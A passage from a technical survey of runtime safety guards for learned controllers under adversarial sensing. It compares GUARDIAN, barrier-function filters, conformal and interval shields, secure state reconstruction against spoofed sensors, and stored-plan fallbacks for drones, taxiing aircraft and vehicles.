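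The proof is by induction. If the true state is recoverable and the action carried out has Φ(S, u) ≥ 0, the next state is recoverable too, because S contains the true state. The difficult case is when even u* has a negative score. With a true state of 4 and a reading of 4.1, the range runs from 4.0 to 4.2. From 4.2, the action −1 leads to 4.04, so no action passes for the whole range, even though −1 takes the true state safely to 3.8.

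Rober and colleagues prove that the best worst-case action, u*, keeps the true state recoverable if there is a single direction in which moving the control further never lowers V(f(s, u, d)) for any state in S from which some action would be unsafe. Under this condition, u* is as far as the actuator can go in that direction. Because the true state is recoverable, some action keeps it recoverable, and u* does too because it goes at least as far in the same direction. If several actions tie for the best score, the proof requires the guard to pick the extreme one, although the formula leaves that choice open.

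The assumption fails when S extends into danger on both sides. If the reading is 0 and the error may reach 3.5, the state 3.5 requires an action of −0.2 or lower, while −3.5 requires one of at least 0.2. No guard using only this observation could guarantee safety, as with the obstacle that may be on the left or the right. Engineers can check the shape of V in advance, but the width of S depends on the image, so the guard has to check it during operation. GUARDIAN's rule provides no separate action for when that check fails.

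### Tests on a runway and among landmarks

In the taxiing test, the network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from an image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimate into a rudder angle of at most 12 degrees either way. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021. From the same starting position, the aircraft left the runway without a guard but stayed on it with GUARDIAN. Each decision took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop computer, well within the tenth of a second between decisions.

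Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the range of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge. The guard commanded the sharpest right turn, which was the safe direction for every state in the range. To check the proof, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 other trajectories consistent with the same images, and none left the runway. All of them replayed the commands from one attacked run with random disturbances, so they support the claim that the guard protects every state in its range, but they don't test the guard against other attacks.

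In the landmark test, a vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks and had to stay inside a 10-by-10-metre square. A network estimated its position and velocity from the last three sets of distances, and an attacker could change each distance by up to 0.05. The attack shifted the estimate towards the centre, so the vehicle drifted outwards. An ordinary reachability guard, which treats the estimate as correct, did not keep all 20 sample trajectories inside the square. GUARDIAN did, whether the landmarks formed a square or a triangle.

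The vehicle was more vulnerable with the triangular layout, where most landmarks lie along one diagonal. Suppose all the landmarks were on one line through the vehicle, the nearest 5 metres away. If the vehicle moved 0.05 metres along the line, every distance would change by the same amount. It could move about 0.7 metres sideways before any distance changed that much. An attacker can therefore hide a much larger movement sideways than along the line. Verification detects this because the calculated range of states becomes wider, and GUARDIAN kept the vehicle further from the edge in those places. A decision took 0.0042 seconds, because the network was smaller than the one for the runway images.

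### Guards based on barrier functions

Many guards use a control barrier function h instead of V. It works like the microgrid's barrier certificate, except that the guard applies the condition to each action instead of to a fixed fallback. If h changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where F is the change that would occur without control and G(x)u is the action's contribution, the condition is

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

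where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The guard carries out the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* adds a margin for an estimate x̂ that may be wrong by up to E:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − E(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants L_F, L_α and L_G limit how fast F, α(h) and G can change between states. The subtracted term is therefore at least as large as any change the error could cause in the condition. It also grows with the size of the action, so a strong correction can cancel much of the safety it provides.

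For large errors, the condition may become impossible to meet. Suppose the action directly sets the rate at which x changes, x must stay between −1 and 1, and the guard uses h = 1 − x² and α(h) = kh. When the estimate x̂ equals the error bound E, an action u contributes at most 2E|u|, and the margin subtracts the same amount. The condition then reduces to 1 − E² ≥ 2E, which is false once E exceeds about 0.41. Yet a safe action exists for any E below 1, because the possible states include at most one of the two edges and the action can move x away from it. The condition fails because it relies on general limits on how much F, G and h can vary instead of checking the possible states themselves.

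*Safety Under State Uncertainty* proposes a robust version that engineers can design without knowing the error:

F(x) + G(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ γ₁‖G(x)‖ + γ₂‖G(x)‖².

Given a false state, the controller applies an action that differs by some amount D from the one it would apply in the true state. This lowers the rate of change of h by at most ‖G(x)‖D. If D is no larger than γ₁, the first term on the right offsets this reduction and the system stays in the original safe set. If D is larger, the proof only shows that α(h) stays above −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). In the example with h = 1 − x², if k, γ₁ and γ₂ are 1 and D can reach 2, this bound allows x to reach about 1.12.

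Any ordinary barrier function also works in this robust version if the controls are unlimited. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* describes this as an advantage over the measurement-robust version, for which a suitable function may not exist. The advantage can disappear with a real actuator, because its controls are limited.

Rober and colleagues compared these guards in a one-dimensional simulation in which the state had to stay between −1 and 1. The sensor was much less precise near the lower edge. By the sensor's formula, a perturbation of 0.1 can make a true state of −1 look like −0.6, but near 0.95 it shifts the estimate by only about 0.02. The controller aimed for −0.95 and then for 0.95, while the perturbation kept the true state at the lowest value consistent with the observation.

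| Guard | Perturbation of 0.1 | Perturbation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious mainly near the lower edge | Safe, more cautious |
| Measurement-robust barrier | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | Sometimes found no action that met its condition |
| Robust barrier | Safe, but equally cautious at both edges | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |
| Robust barrier with adaptive margin | Crossed the lower edge | Guarantee covers only an enlarged set |

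The state can move at most 0.0101 in one step, so every action is safe when the state is within 0.9899 of zero. GUARDIAN's guarantee therefore holds unless the range of possible states extends past both −0.9899 and 0.9899. With this sensor, that can't happen until the perturbation reaches about 0.75, assuming the verification method calculates the range exactly.

This comparison comes from the GUARDIAN paper itself, which acknowledges that the other guards weren't designed for adversarial attacks. It also uses a sensor with very uneven precision, which favours a method that recalculates the range for each observation. The results illustrate real differences between the conditions, but a single one-dimensional example can't show how often those differences matter in practice.

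### What GUARDIAN's guarantee requires

The guarantee requires a known ε. It covers small changes to every pixel, but not a sticker on the runway that turns a few pixels from dark to bright. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can change a few sensors by any amount. Defending against that attacker calls for cross-checks between sensors.

It also requires a limit on the estimator's ordinary error e. Rober and colleagues propose determining this limit by calibration after training. If the calibration images don't include fog or low sun, the true error may exceed the limit even without an attack.

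The proof covers only a single control, which has one extreme in the safe direction, such as full right rudder. When there are two controls, several combinations can be extreme, and the best one for the worst state in the range may not be the best for the true state. The landmark vehicle has two controls, but its motion splits into two independent parts with one control each. Rober and colleagues say the method may also work in practice with several controls.

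Calculating V usually requires a grid over all possible states. With 100 points for each state variable, the aircraft's three variables need a million points, and a system with six variables would need a trillion. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, though it only has to be done once, before operation. Rober and colleagues suggest learning an approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee would then also depend on how good the approximation is.

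*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) addresses the case where no error limit is available in advance. It uses a score of the perception network's uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. The method finds the largest ratio of actual error to this score on calibration data. In operation, it multiplies that ratio by the current score and uses the product in place of E in the measurement-robust condition, so the margin grows when the images look unfamiliar. Simulations with a small race car and a walking robot support the method, but Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance. They also didn't design it for attacks. As with EnsembleDAgger, the networks may agree when given a false image, which would keep the margin small.

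### Errors known only as probabilities

Engineers know only the error rate of many perception networks. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) turn such data into a set of possible states. Their network assigns an image to one of 15 combinations of position and heading on a taxiway. Conformal prediction uses labelled images held out from training to set a cut-off, and the set includes every state that the network rates above it. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the set contains the true state for at least 95 per cent of new images on average. The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield, designed for known states, would permit it in every state in the set.

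The 95 per cent figure holds only if the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An attacker who perturbs only the new images breaks this condition. The shield can also break it without an attack, because it changes which actions the aircraft takes and therefore which images it receives. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee under imperfect perception to future work. For perfect perception, they prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the shield always leaves some action available, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a λ of 0.1 and 30 steps, this limit is 96 per cent.

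The researchers tested confidence levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent in a simulation with a small robot in place of the aircraft. Higher confidence produced larger sets of possible states and fewer failures, but the robot got stuck more often because the shield permitted no action. At 95 per cent, the robot completed more runs than it did with a shield that trusted the network's single best estimate. None of these tests included an attack.

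*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (April 2026) uses more of the available information. From labelled data, it estimates an interval for the probability of each perception result in each true state. As the system moves, the shield calculates how probable each state could be, given all the actions and observations so far. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β for every set of perception probabilities within the intervals.

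The paper works through an example with two states. At first, the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The next observation has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new probability of state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is acceptable only in state 1, a shield with β = 0.5 permits it and one with β = 0.6 doesn't.

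The guarantee contains two probabilities. The intervals estimated from the labelled data contain the true perception rates with probability at least λ (here the confidence in the data, not a risk). If they do, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in its safe set for one more step. In the taxiing test γ was 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps was only 36 per cent. In the observed runs, 66 to 73 per cent had no failure. None of these figures applies to an attack that pushes the perception rates outside the intervals.

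The adversary in the experiments had to choose one set of perception rates within the learned intervals and keep it for the whole run, so it couldn't pick a particular false observation at a critical moment. The search for harmful rates was also small, with 5 simulated runs for each candidate. At β = 0.95, the taxiing system failed in 27 per cent of runs against this adversary and in 34 per cent when the rates were drawn at random from the intervals. With 200 runs in each condition, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the adversary was weak.

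The same paper compares its shield with the conformal one on simulated taxiing data. The table gives results as percentages of runs, at the setting where each shield had the fewest failures. The first figure in each cell is for random rates and the second is for the adversary.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 15.5 | 85.5 / 84 | 2 / 0.5 |
| Interval-based | 32 / 39 | 46 / 41 | 22 / 20 |

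The conformal shield had fewer failures largely because it stopped almost every run. This is reasonable if stopping is harmless, as it may be for a taxiing aircraft, but a drone in flight would need another controller to take over. The interval-based shield also requires much more computation and was impractical for the two larger test systems, with 82 and 344 states.

### Giving the policy a worst-case view

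A guard can also feed the learned policy the worst state the observation allows. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, July 2026) tests this on small delivery drones that fly fixed routes and avoid each other by changing speed. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near-collision. The attacker can falsify satellite position readings by up to 60 metres in each coordinate and speed readings by up to 2 metres per second. A severity R between 0 and 1 scales both limits.

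For each pair of drones, the guard calculates the most dangerous situation consistent with the readings by moving the reported positions closer together and increasing the closing speed. Zongo and Wei compared two ways to use this result. Action filtering checks the policy's action with a barrier function and replaces it if necessary. Observation filtering gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as if they were real and carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

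Action filtering made no measurable difference to safety. The barrier function looks only one second ahead, but the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Zongo and Wei conclude that the overrides disrupted those manoeuvres. When they gave more weight to closing speed in the barrier function, the guarded drones did worse than unguarded ones.

With observation filtering, average near-collisions per episode fell from 0.24 to 0.02. The table shows the results for a guard with an assumed severity of 0.7.

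| Actual severity R | Near-collisions without filtering | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With accurate readings, filtering raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08. Each condition had only 100 episodes, so these rates correspond to about 2 and 8 near-collisions, and the size of the increase is uncertain. The assumed severity also matters, because near-collisions remained frequent when the guard was set to assume a severity of only 0.1 and the actual severity reached 0.25.

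The drones also lose efficiency, because they slow down earlier and more often than the real traffic requires. Zongo and Wei expect longer flights and lower traffic capacity, but they measured neither. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres, which suggests the loss of efficiency could be substantial on crowded routes.

Observation filtering provides no certificate, because the policy still makes every decision and may respond badly to the worst-case view. Zongo and Wei point out that action filtering can offer a provable guarantee. In their tests, however, near-collisions continued even though some action almost always met the barrier condition. The filter's prediction included its own drone's change of speed but not the other drone's, so meeting the condition didn't ensure separation. Both filters also assumed correct headings. An attacker who could falsify headings too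 might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing.

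## Drones that cross-check redundant sensors

GUARDIAN's guarantee covers small changes to every pixel, but an attacker who takes over a satellite receiver can make it report a position kilometres away. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, analysed an attacker who can replace sensor readings with any values but can reach only a limited number of sensors. The guard is given this limit, s, but not the identities of the attacked sensors. The model assumes that these sensors stay the same throughout, because an attacker usually needs much longer to take over another sensor than the guard needs to estimate the state. The model also covers attacks on the link between a sensor and the controller.

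### When a majority settles the matter

Suppose three sensors measure a drone's height and report 10, 10 and 14 metres. If at most one reading is false, the drone must be at 10 metres, because a height of 14 would require two false readings. If two may be false, the height could also be 14, since the attacker may have made the other two sensors report 10. The guard then has two plausible states and no way to choose between them.

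If up to s sensors give false readings, a majority vote is reliable when at least 2s + 1 sensors measure the same quantity, because the correct sensors then outnumber the false ones. Fawzi and colleagues extend this to sensors that measure different quantities over several steps. Recovering the drone's state then requires that, for any two different states, more than 2s sensors would give different readings at some step.

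To see why, suppose that only 2s sensors distinguish state a from state b, and split them into two groups of s. The first group reports what it would in state a, and the second reports what it would in state b. The state could be a, with the second group false, or b, with the first group false. Both explanations require s false sensors, so the drone can't determine from these readings which state is the true one.

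Equivalently, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed. Suppose a drone has two position sensors and two velocity sensors for each direction. It can compute its velocity from successive positions, but it can't compute its position from velocities alone. It can therefore lose any one sensor, but not both position sensors for the same direction. If one position sensor gives false readings, the drone may be left with two plausible positions. A third position sensor for each direction would let it identify the correct one.

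### The secure safety filter

*Secure Safety Filter*, by Tan, Sundar and colleagues, describes a guard that works even when several states remain plausible. Its state reconstructor lists those states, and a program then chooses an action that is safe for all of them.

With p sensors, the reconstructor checks every set of p − s sensors, assuming each time that the whole set is uncompromised. It finds the past state that best matches the set's readings over the last few steps, given the actions the drone has carried out since. Noise prevents an exact match, but if the mismatch is larger than noise could cause, at least one sensor in the set is compromised and the reconstructor discards the set. Otherwise it uses the drone's model to calculate the present state from the past one. At least one set contains only uncompromised sensors, so one of the results is always close to the true state.

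The model is x′ = Ax + Bu, and the drone is safe if Hx + q ≥ 0, with one row of H for each side of its permitted area. Given a proposed action u_nom, the guard solves a quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to HBu + H(A − (1 − γ)I)xᵢ + γq − Δᵢ ≥ 0 for every plausible state xᵢ.

Apart from Δᵢ, the constraint is a discrete-time control barrier condition. The safety margin Hx + q may shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step, so it never becomes negative. Δᵢ accounts for how far xᵢ may be from the true state because of noise.

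Suppose the drone follows velocity commands immediately, the guard runs every 0.05 seconds, the boundary is at 3 metres and γ is 0.1. The drone may then approach the boundary from position x at no more than 2(3 − x) metres per second. If the plausible positions are 1 and 2.5 metres, the limits are 4 and 1 metres per second. When the learned policy outputs 2 metres per second, the guard reduces it to 1. Noise of up to 0.05 metres lowers this to between 0.8 and 0.9. If the drone is really at 1 metre, the guard has slowed it unnecessarily.

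The safety proof assumes that the program always has a solution, but an attacker may be able to prevent this. Suppose the permitted area runs from −3 to 3, the drone is at −2.9 and a false sensor reading puts it at 4. The drone would have to move left at 2 metres per second or more to return from 4, but may move left at no more than 0.2 from −2.9, so no velocity satisfies both limits. A guard that had kept the drone inside the area from the start could rule out the position at 4. The published program includes it, which makes sense if the guard may have to take over when the drone is already outside, as it did in the tests.

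When the program has no solution, the guard falls back to commanding zero velocity, which doesn't depend on the position readings. However, a moving drone needs some distance to stop, and its flight controller needs a velocity estimate. The theorem doesn't account for either.

### Simulated and real flights

Tan and colleagues tested the guard on a quadrotor that flew around a square at constant height. They gave the guard two readings each of two position coordinates and two velocities, eight in total, and assumed that at most one was false. The guard used a simplified model in which the drone follows velocity commands with a short lag, and the drone's ordinary flight controller handled the rest. The sampling interval was 0.05 seconds.

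In the software-in-the-loop test, the real flight-control software flew a simulated drone. The permitted area extended 6 metres from the centre in each direction, and the waypoints were at 5.7 metres, leaving a margin of 0.3 metres. In the hardware test, the boundary was at 3 metres and the waypoints at 2.8, leaving 0.2 metres. Each flight began with an ordinary safety filter and no attack. The researchers then falsified one reading of the x-position, and later switched on the secure filter. The table shows what happened between those two steps.

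| Attack on one x-position reading | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a constant value | Left the area (reading fixed at 2) | Left the area (reading fixed at 2.5) |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside (standard deviation 0.5) | Stayed inside (standard deviation 0.75) |
| Multiplied by a constant | Left the area (factor 0.2) | Left the area (factor 0.25) |
| Shifted by a constant | Stayed inside (shift 0.5) | Left the area (shift 1.5) |

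With the secure filter on, the drone returned to the permitted area whenever it left and continued its route safely. In simulation, the result for the small shift was also safe, which Tan and colleagues attribute to the margin at the boundary. However, the shift was larger than the margin, so the way the controller combined the two position readings probably helped too.

A position reading that stays at 2.5 while the drone moves in that direction contradicts the velocity readings. A steady shift of 1.5 metres doesn't contradict them, just as with the constant error in the braking example, so both positions remain plausible. The guard must then keep both x and x + 1.5 below 3, which keeps the real drone below 1.5 metres and away from the waypoints at 2.8. This matches the hardware result, in which the drone flew more cautiously on the right side.

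The hardware test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, which the attack then altered in software. Ordinary sensor errors therefore never made the two sets disagree. The attack also left the main flight controller's estimates untouched, so the drone would have had an accurate velocity to work from if it fell back to stopping. Tan and colleagues plan tests with independent readings and physical attacks on the sensors.

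### Safe sets that an attacker cannot confuse

In their 2024 paper on linear systems, Tan and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the state can still be determined after the removal of any 2s sensors, only the true state is plausible. If this holds only for the removal of any s sensors, there may be several plausible states, but always a finite number. If even that fails, there can be infinitely many, and the attacker can falsify the readings without being detected.

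For the middle case, with more than 2s sensors, the paper gives a condition on the safe set that guarantees a safe action under every possible attack. If some group of p − 2s sensors can't distinguish two states, those states must have the same safety margin Hx + q now and at every later step under the same actions. Every plausible state then imposes the same constraint, so the guard can apply an ordinary barrier condition to any one of them.

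If only one of the eight sensors on the paper's simulated vehicle can be false, instead of three, the attacker can create doubt about a position but not about a velocity. This is because velocity can also be calculated from the position readings. A safe set that limits only velocities therefore meets the condition. The drone's permitted area limits position, so it doesn't meet the condition, and the flight tests had to rely on the program having a solution each time.

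Tan and colleagues acknowledge that planning for every possible attack may be too pessimistic. A robot can often start in a safe place and stay still while it collects its first readings, which takes four steps for the vehicle. After that, the guard needs to account for only the states consistent with the actual data.

### The cost of trying every combination

If s of the p sensors are false, the reconstructor has to examine p!/[(p − s)! s!] sets of sensors. That is 8 sets for 8 sensors with 1 false, and 462 sets for 11 sensors with 5 false. For 30 sensors with 10 false, it is about 30 million, far too many to check 20 times a second.

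Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, proved that the problem is NP-hard. Unless a widely held conjecture is wrong, no method can solve every case in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. However, many systems have structure that makes the problem easier. Mao and colleagues split the state into components that evolve independently, each associated with an eigenvalue of A. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can each determine a component on their own, the reconstructor can find that component's value by majority vote. It then adds the components together without examining combinations of sensors.

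Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, adapted the vote to cases with too few sensors for a reliable majority. In one of their simulations, an attacker controlled 5 of 11 sensors, and at least nine sensors could determine each of the four components. At least four of those nine were uncompromised, so the guard could reject any value with fewer than four votes. The attacker's five sensors could give four votes to at most one false value, which left at most two possible values for each component.

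Two values for each of four components give at most 16 combinations, but with 30 components there could be more than a billion. To avoid going through every combination, the faster guard takes the most dangerous value of each component for each safety constraint and adds these together. This requires at most 60 values for 30 components. The result is at least as strict as the exact constraint, so the guard remains safe.

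However, the faster guard may be stricter than necessary. Suppose safety depends on the difference between two components, and the only plausible states are (1, 1) and (3, 3). The difference is zero in both, but the faster guard may combine the 3 from one state with the 1 from the other and allow for a difference of 2. Checking the combinations for some of the components makes the guard less strict but takes more computation.

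In the simulation with 11 sensors, the system left its permitted area without a guard and stayed inside with either the exact or the faster guard. The faster guard kept the system further from the boundary and changed the proposed actions more. Tan and colleagues gave the system a separate control for each state variable so that a safe action always existed, and left sensor noise for later work. The published method also doesn't directly fit the drone, because it requires a single sensor to determine all the components that share an eigenvalue. The drone's two directions have the same eigenvalues, but each sensor measures only one direction. Treating the directions separately would avoid this problem.

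### Protecting a policy that believes the attacker

The proofs hold however the nominal controller chooses its action, so it can be a learned policy that reads only false sensors. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, tested almost this situation with a simulated wheeled vehicle, although its controller followed a fixed curve and wasn't a neural network. Five sensors measured the vehicle's two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. The attacker falsified both position readings, which were the only ones the remote controller received. The guard on board received all five readings.

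The false readings showed the vehicle following its intended curve, but without the secure filter it left the 6-metre-wide band it had to stay in. With the filter, it stayed inside the band, and the guard changed the commands only near the edge.

The theorem for nonlinear systems again assumes that the program has a solution. In the version without modelling errors, a solution always exists if the sensors left after removing any 2s of them still determine the state. The guard can then recover the true state and could in principle pass it to the learned policy, which could then do its task properly as well as safely. When several states remain plausible, the guard can keep the vehicle safe, but the policy may still steer towards the wrong destination within the permitted area.

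*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related guard that uses the designer's list of which groups of sensors an attacker might falsify. For each group, the guard estimates the state without that group's sensors. It then looks for an action that is safe for all the estimates. If none exists, it compares these estimates with others made from fewer sensors and discards those that look false. In a driving simulation with one of two satellite receivers under attack, a robot with an ordinary guard hit a pedestrian, while one with the fault-tolerant guard avoided the pedestrian and stayed on the road.

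That test gave the guard a large advantage. The list included only the second reading of each position coordinate, so the designer knew that the first readings and the heading had not been tampered with. The designer could have ignored the two suspect readings and still determined the state. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and relies on a barrier function learned by a neural network. Its proof requires the training points to become arbitrarily close together, which no finite training set can achieve.

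### One attack on several sensors

A limit on the number of false sensors is useful only if an attacker needs separate effort to falsify each one. On the drone, each set of positions and velocities comes from one estimator, which combines data from several instruments. A spoofed satellite signal that gradually shifts the estimated position could falsify the position and velocity readings together. If the guard is designed for only one false reading, every set of seven readings may then contain a contradiction, in which case the reconstructor will discard every set.

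The published algorithm adds a safety constraint for each set that passes the check. If none passes, the program has no constraints and returns the learned policy's proposal unchanged. The guard should instead switch to the fallback in this case, because the absence of a passing set proves that at least one of the assumed limits on false sensors, noise or modelling errors is wrong.

If an attack affects all the position sensors in the same way, the guard may not detect it. Suppose both satellite receivers accept the same false signal and report a position 5 metres too far to the right, while the velocity readings remain correct. Every set of seven readings is consistent, so the guard finds a single plausible position and calculates an action that is safe for that false position. Stopping would keep the drone inside its permitted area if it had not already left, but the guard does not trigger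 this fallback when the readings are consistent.

If the guard assumed two false sensors instead of one, it would detect the uncertainty but couldn't resolve it. It would have to allow for both position sensors for one direction being false, and the velocities alone would be consistent with any position in that direction. No action could meet the safety condition for all those positions. More receivers of the same kind wouldn't help if they all accepted the same false signal. The drone would need a position measurement that the attack can't affect, for example from a camera that recognises landmarks.

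## Fallbacks that rely on earlier observations

An attacker who corrupts every sensor on a drone still can't change the readings taken before the attack. A guard can use those earlier readings to prepare a plan in advance or to predict what the sensors should be reporting now. This protection weakens over time because the drone keeps moving and no model can predict its current state exactly from its past.

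### Keeping a stored plan

Model predictive control makes a new plan at every step, which can be slow. For a simulated quadcopter that needed a new action every tenth of a second, planning took more than 1.5 seconds in tests by Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*. They therefore trained a network to output the whole sequence of planned actions at once, and added a guard that keeps a stored plan as the fallback. At each step, the guard works as follows:

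1. It simulates the network's sequence from the current state. The sequence is feasible if all states and actions stay within their limits and the last state lies in a terminal set, an invariant set in which a simple terminal controller keeps the system safe.
2. If the sequence is feasible and costs no more than the stored plan, it replaces the stored plan. The cost adds up a penalty ℓ at each step for distance from the target and for effort, plus a penalty for the final state.
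3. The guard carries out the first action of the plan it has chosen.
4. It deletes that action from the plan and appends the terminal controller's action at the end. The result is the stored plan for the next step.

The theorem guarantees safety for any network, as long as the system starts with a feasible plan. If the chosen plan is feasible and the model is exact, the next state is the one the plan predicted. The remaining actions are still feasible from there, and the appended action keeps the final state in the terminal set, so the guard always has a feasible plan. It doesn't need a map of the recoverable region, because having a feasible plan proves that the current state is recoverable.

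The system also converges to its target. Moving one step along the plan lowers the plan's cost by at least the penalty ℓ, and the guard never switches to a plan with a higher cost. The penalties over the whole run therefore add up to at most the cost of the first plan, which is only possible if the state approaches the target.

In simulation, the network alone stayed within the limits in 99.9 per cent of runs with a chemical reactor and 84.8 per cent with a quadcopter near a wall. With the guard, it stayed within them in every run. The guard used the stored plan 8 per cent of the time on the quadcopter, mostly because the network's sequence would have broken a limit, and 49 per cent of the time on the reactor, almost always because of cost.

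Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, explain that close to the target both costs approach zero, so the guard rejects good sequences over tiny differences. Their guard accepts a feasible sequence if

cost of the sequence ≤ cost of the stored plan + min(r, ηℓ),

where r is a fixed cap, ℓ is the penalty for the previous step and η is below 1. They used an η of 0.9. Moving along the plan then lowers the cost by at least ℓ, and accepting a new sequence raises it by at most 0.9ℓ, so the cost still falls by at least a tenth of ℓ at every step and the system still converges. A fixed allowance would not guarantee this.

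The relaxed test raised the share of the network's sequences that the guard applied from 36 to 98 per cent on a simulated vehicle and from 4 to 97 per cent on a robot arm. Across four systems, the networks alone broke a limit in 0.6 to 7 per cent of runs, and the guarded networks never did. However, a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the network contributes much. When the first plan was optimal, replaying it gave a control cost at most 1.6 per cent higher than full model predictive control, and on the arm the cost was slightly lower than with the network. The network was more useful when the first plan was poor. Replaying such a plan raised the cost by 11 to 71 per cent over full model predictive control, and using the network reduced this excess to between 0.1 and 5.3 per cent.

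### How a false reading displaces a good plan

Both theorems assume that the guard simulates each sequence from the true state. Suppose a drone is hovering at its target, 0.15 metres from a wall, and its stored plan is to stay there. An attack makes it appear 0.2 metres further from the wall than it is. The network proposes moving 0.2 metres towards the wall and then stopping. From the reported position, the proposal is feasible and has a lower objective value than the stored plan, which appears to leave the drone 0.2 metres off target. The guard therefore accepts the proposal, and the drone hits the wall.

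The stored plan would have kept the drone safe, but the guard evaluated it using the false position. In Clement and colleagues' algorithm, the attack would also affect the stored plan, because each action includes a correction calculated from the latest reading. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't extend to uncertain measurements. They tested the arm's network with random noise, and its success rate stayed at about 91 per cent with errors up to 10 milliradians in the joint angles and 10 milliradians per second in the joint velocities. But they ran that test without the guard, and random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

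The model has to be accurate too. If a gust moves the drone 2 centimetres, the rest of the plan starts 2 centimetres from where the guard checked it, and a plan that passes close to a wall may no longer be safe. Hose and colleagues leave the handling of model errors to future work.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a guard that stores a sequence of commands only if it is permanently safe. This means that the system stays within its limits under every allowed disturbance while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. For example, a car might pull over and stop, or a group of aircraft might fly in separate circles. Neither the learned policy nor the controller that prepares these sequences needs a safety proof, because the guard checks every new sequence before replacing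 the old one with it. In a simulation of 15 F-16 fighters crossing a circle, two aircraft collided under the control of neural networks without the guard, but with it all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

These stored commands don't depend on new readings, so if the guard checked them from a true state, they remain safe however false the later readings are, provided that the disturbances stay within their limits. The danger is that the guard will replace them with a sequence it checked from a false state. During an attack, it should therefore stop accepting new sequences and carry out the stored one, but it needs an alarm to detect the attack.

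### A recovery plan for when the camera fails

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* combines a stored plan with such an alarm. It assumes that errors in the camera-based state estimate normally stay within a set limit. For a taxiing aircraft, this limit was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. The aircraft also has a speed measurement that is always correct.

At each step, the controller calculates an ordinary plan and a recovery plan that start with the same action. The recovery plan may use only the reliable measurement. It must lead safely to a recovery set for every allowed disturbance and every estimation error within the limit. Once the system is in this set, a simple controller can keep it safe without the camera. For the aircraft, the set contains the states in which it is stopped on the runway.

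If the monitor raises an alarm, the guard discards the new estimate and continues with the recovery plan from the previous step. The aircraft has already carried out that plan's first action, so it is still on the planned course. According to the first theorem, the system then stays safe forever, however large the camera's errors become, provided no error exceeded the limit before the alarm.

The monitor gives each image an anomaly score. To calibrate it, engineers record the score at the first moment in each run when the estimation error exceeds the limit. They then set the alarm threshold so that only about a share δ of these recorded failures would have gone unnoticed. With n recorded failures, the probability that the system stays safe for a whole run is at least

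1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D,

where D measures how much failures in operation differ statistically from the recorded ones. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. With 99 recorded failures, a δ of 0.04 and a D of 0, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

An attacker can make D large, because images that cause a large error but receive a low anomaly score may be unlike any failure in the calibration data. When D is 1, the formula gives no guarantee.

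A missed alarm is dangerous because the controller then calculates its next recovery plan from a false estimate. An alarm that comes one step late can have the same effect. By then, the controller has overwritten the last sound plan and acted on the false estimate, so the aircraft may have left the course for which the old plan was safe. A false alarm only reduces performance, but the loss can be large because the method cannot return to normal operation after a fallback.

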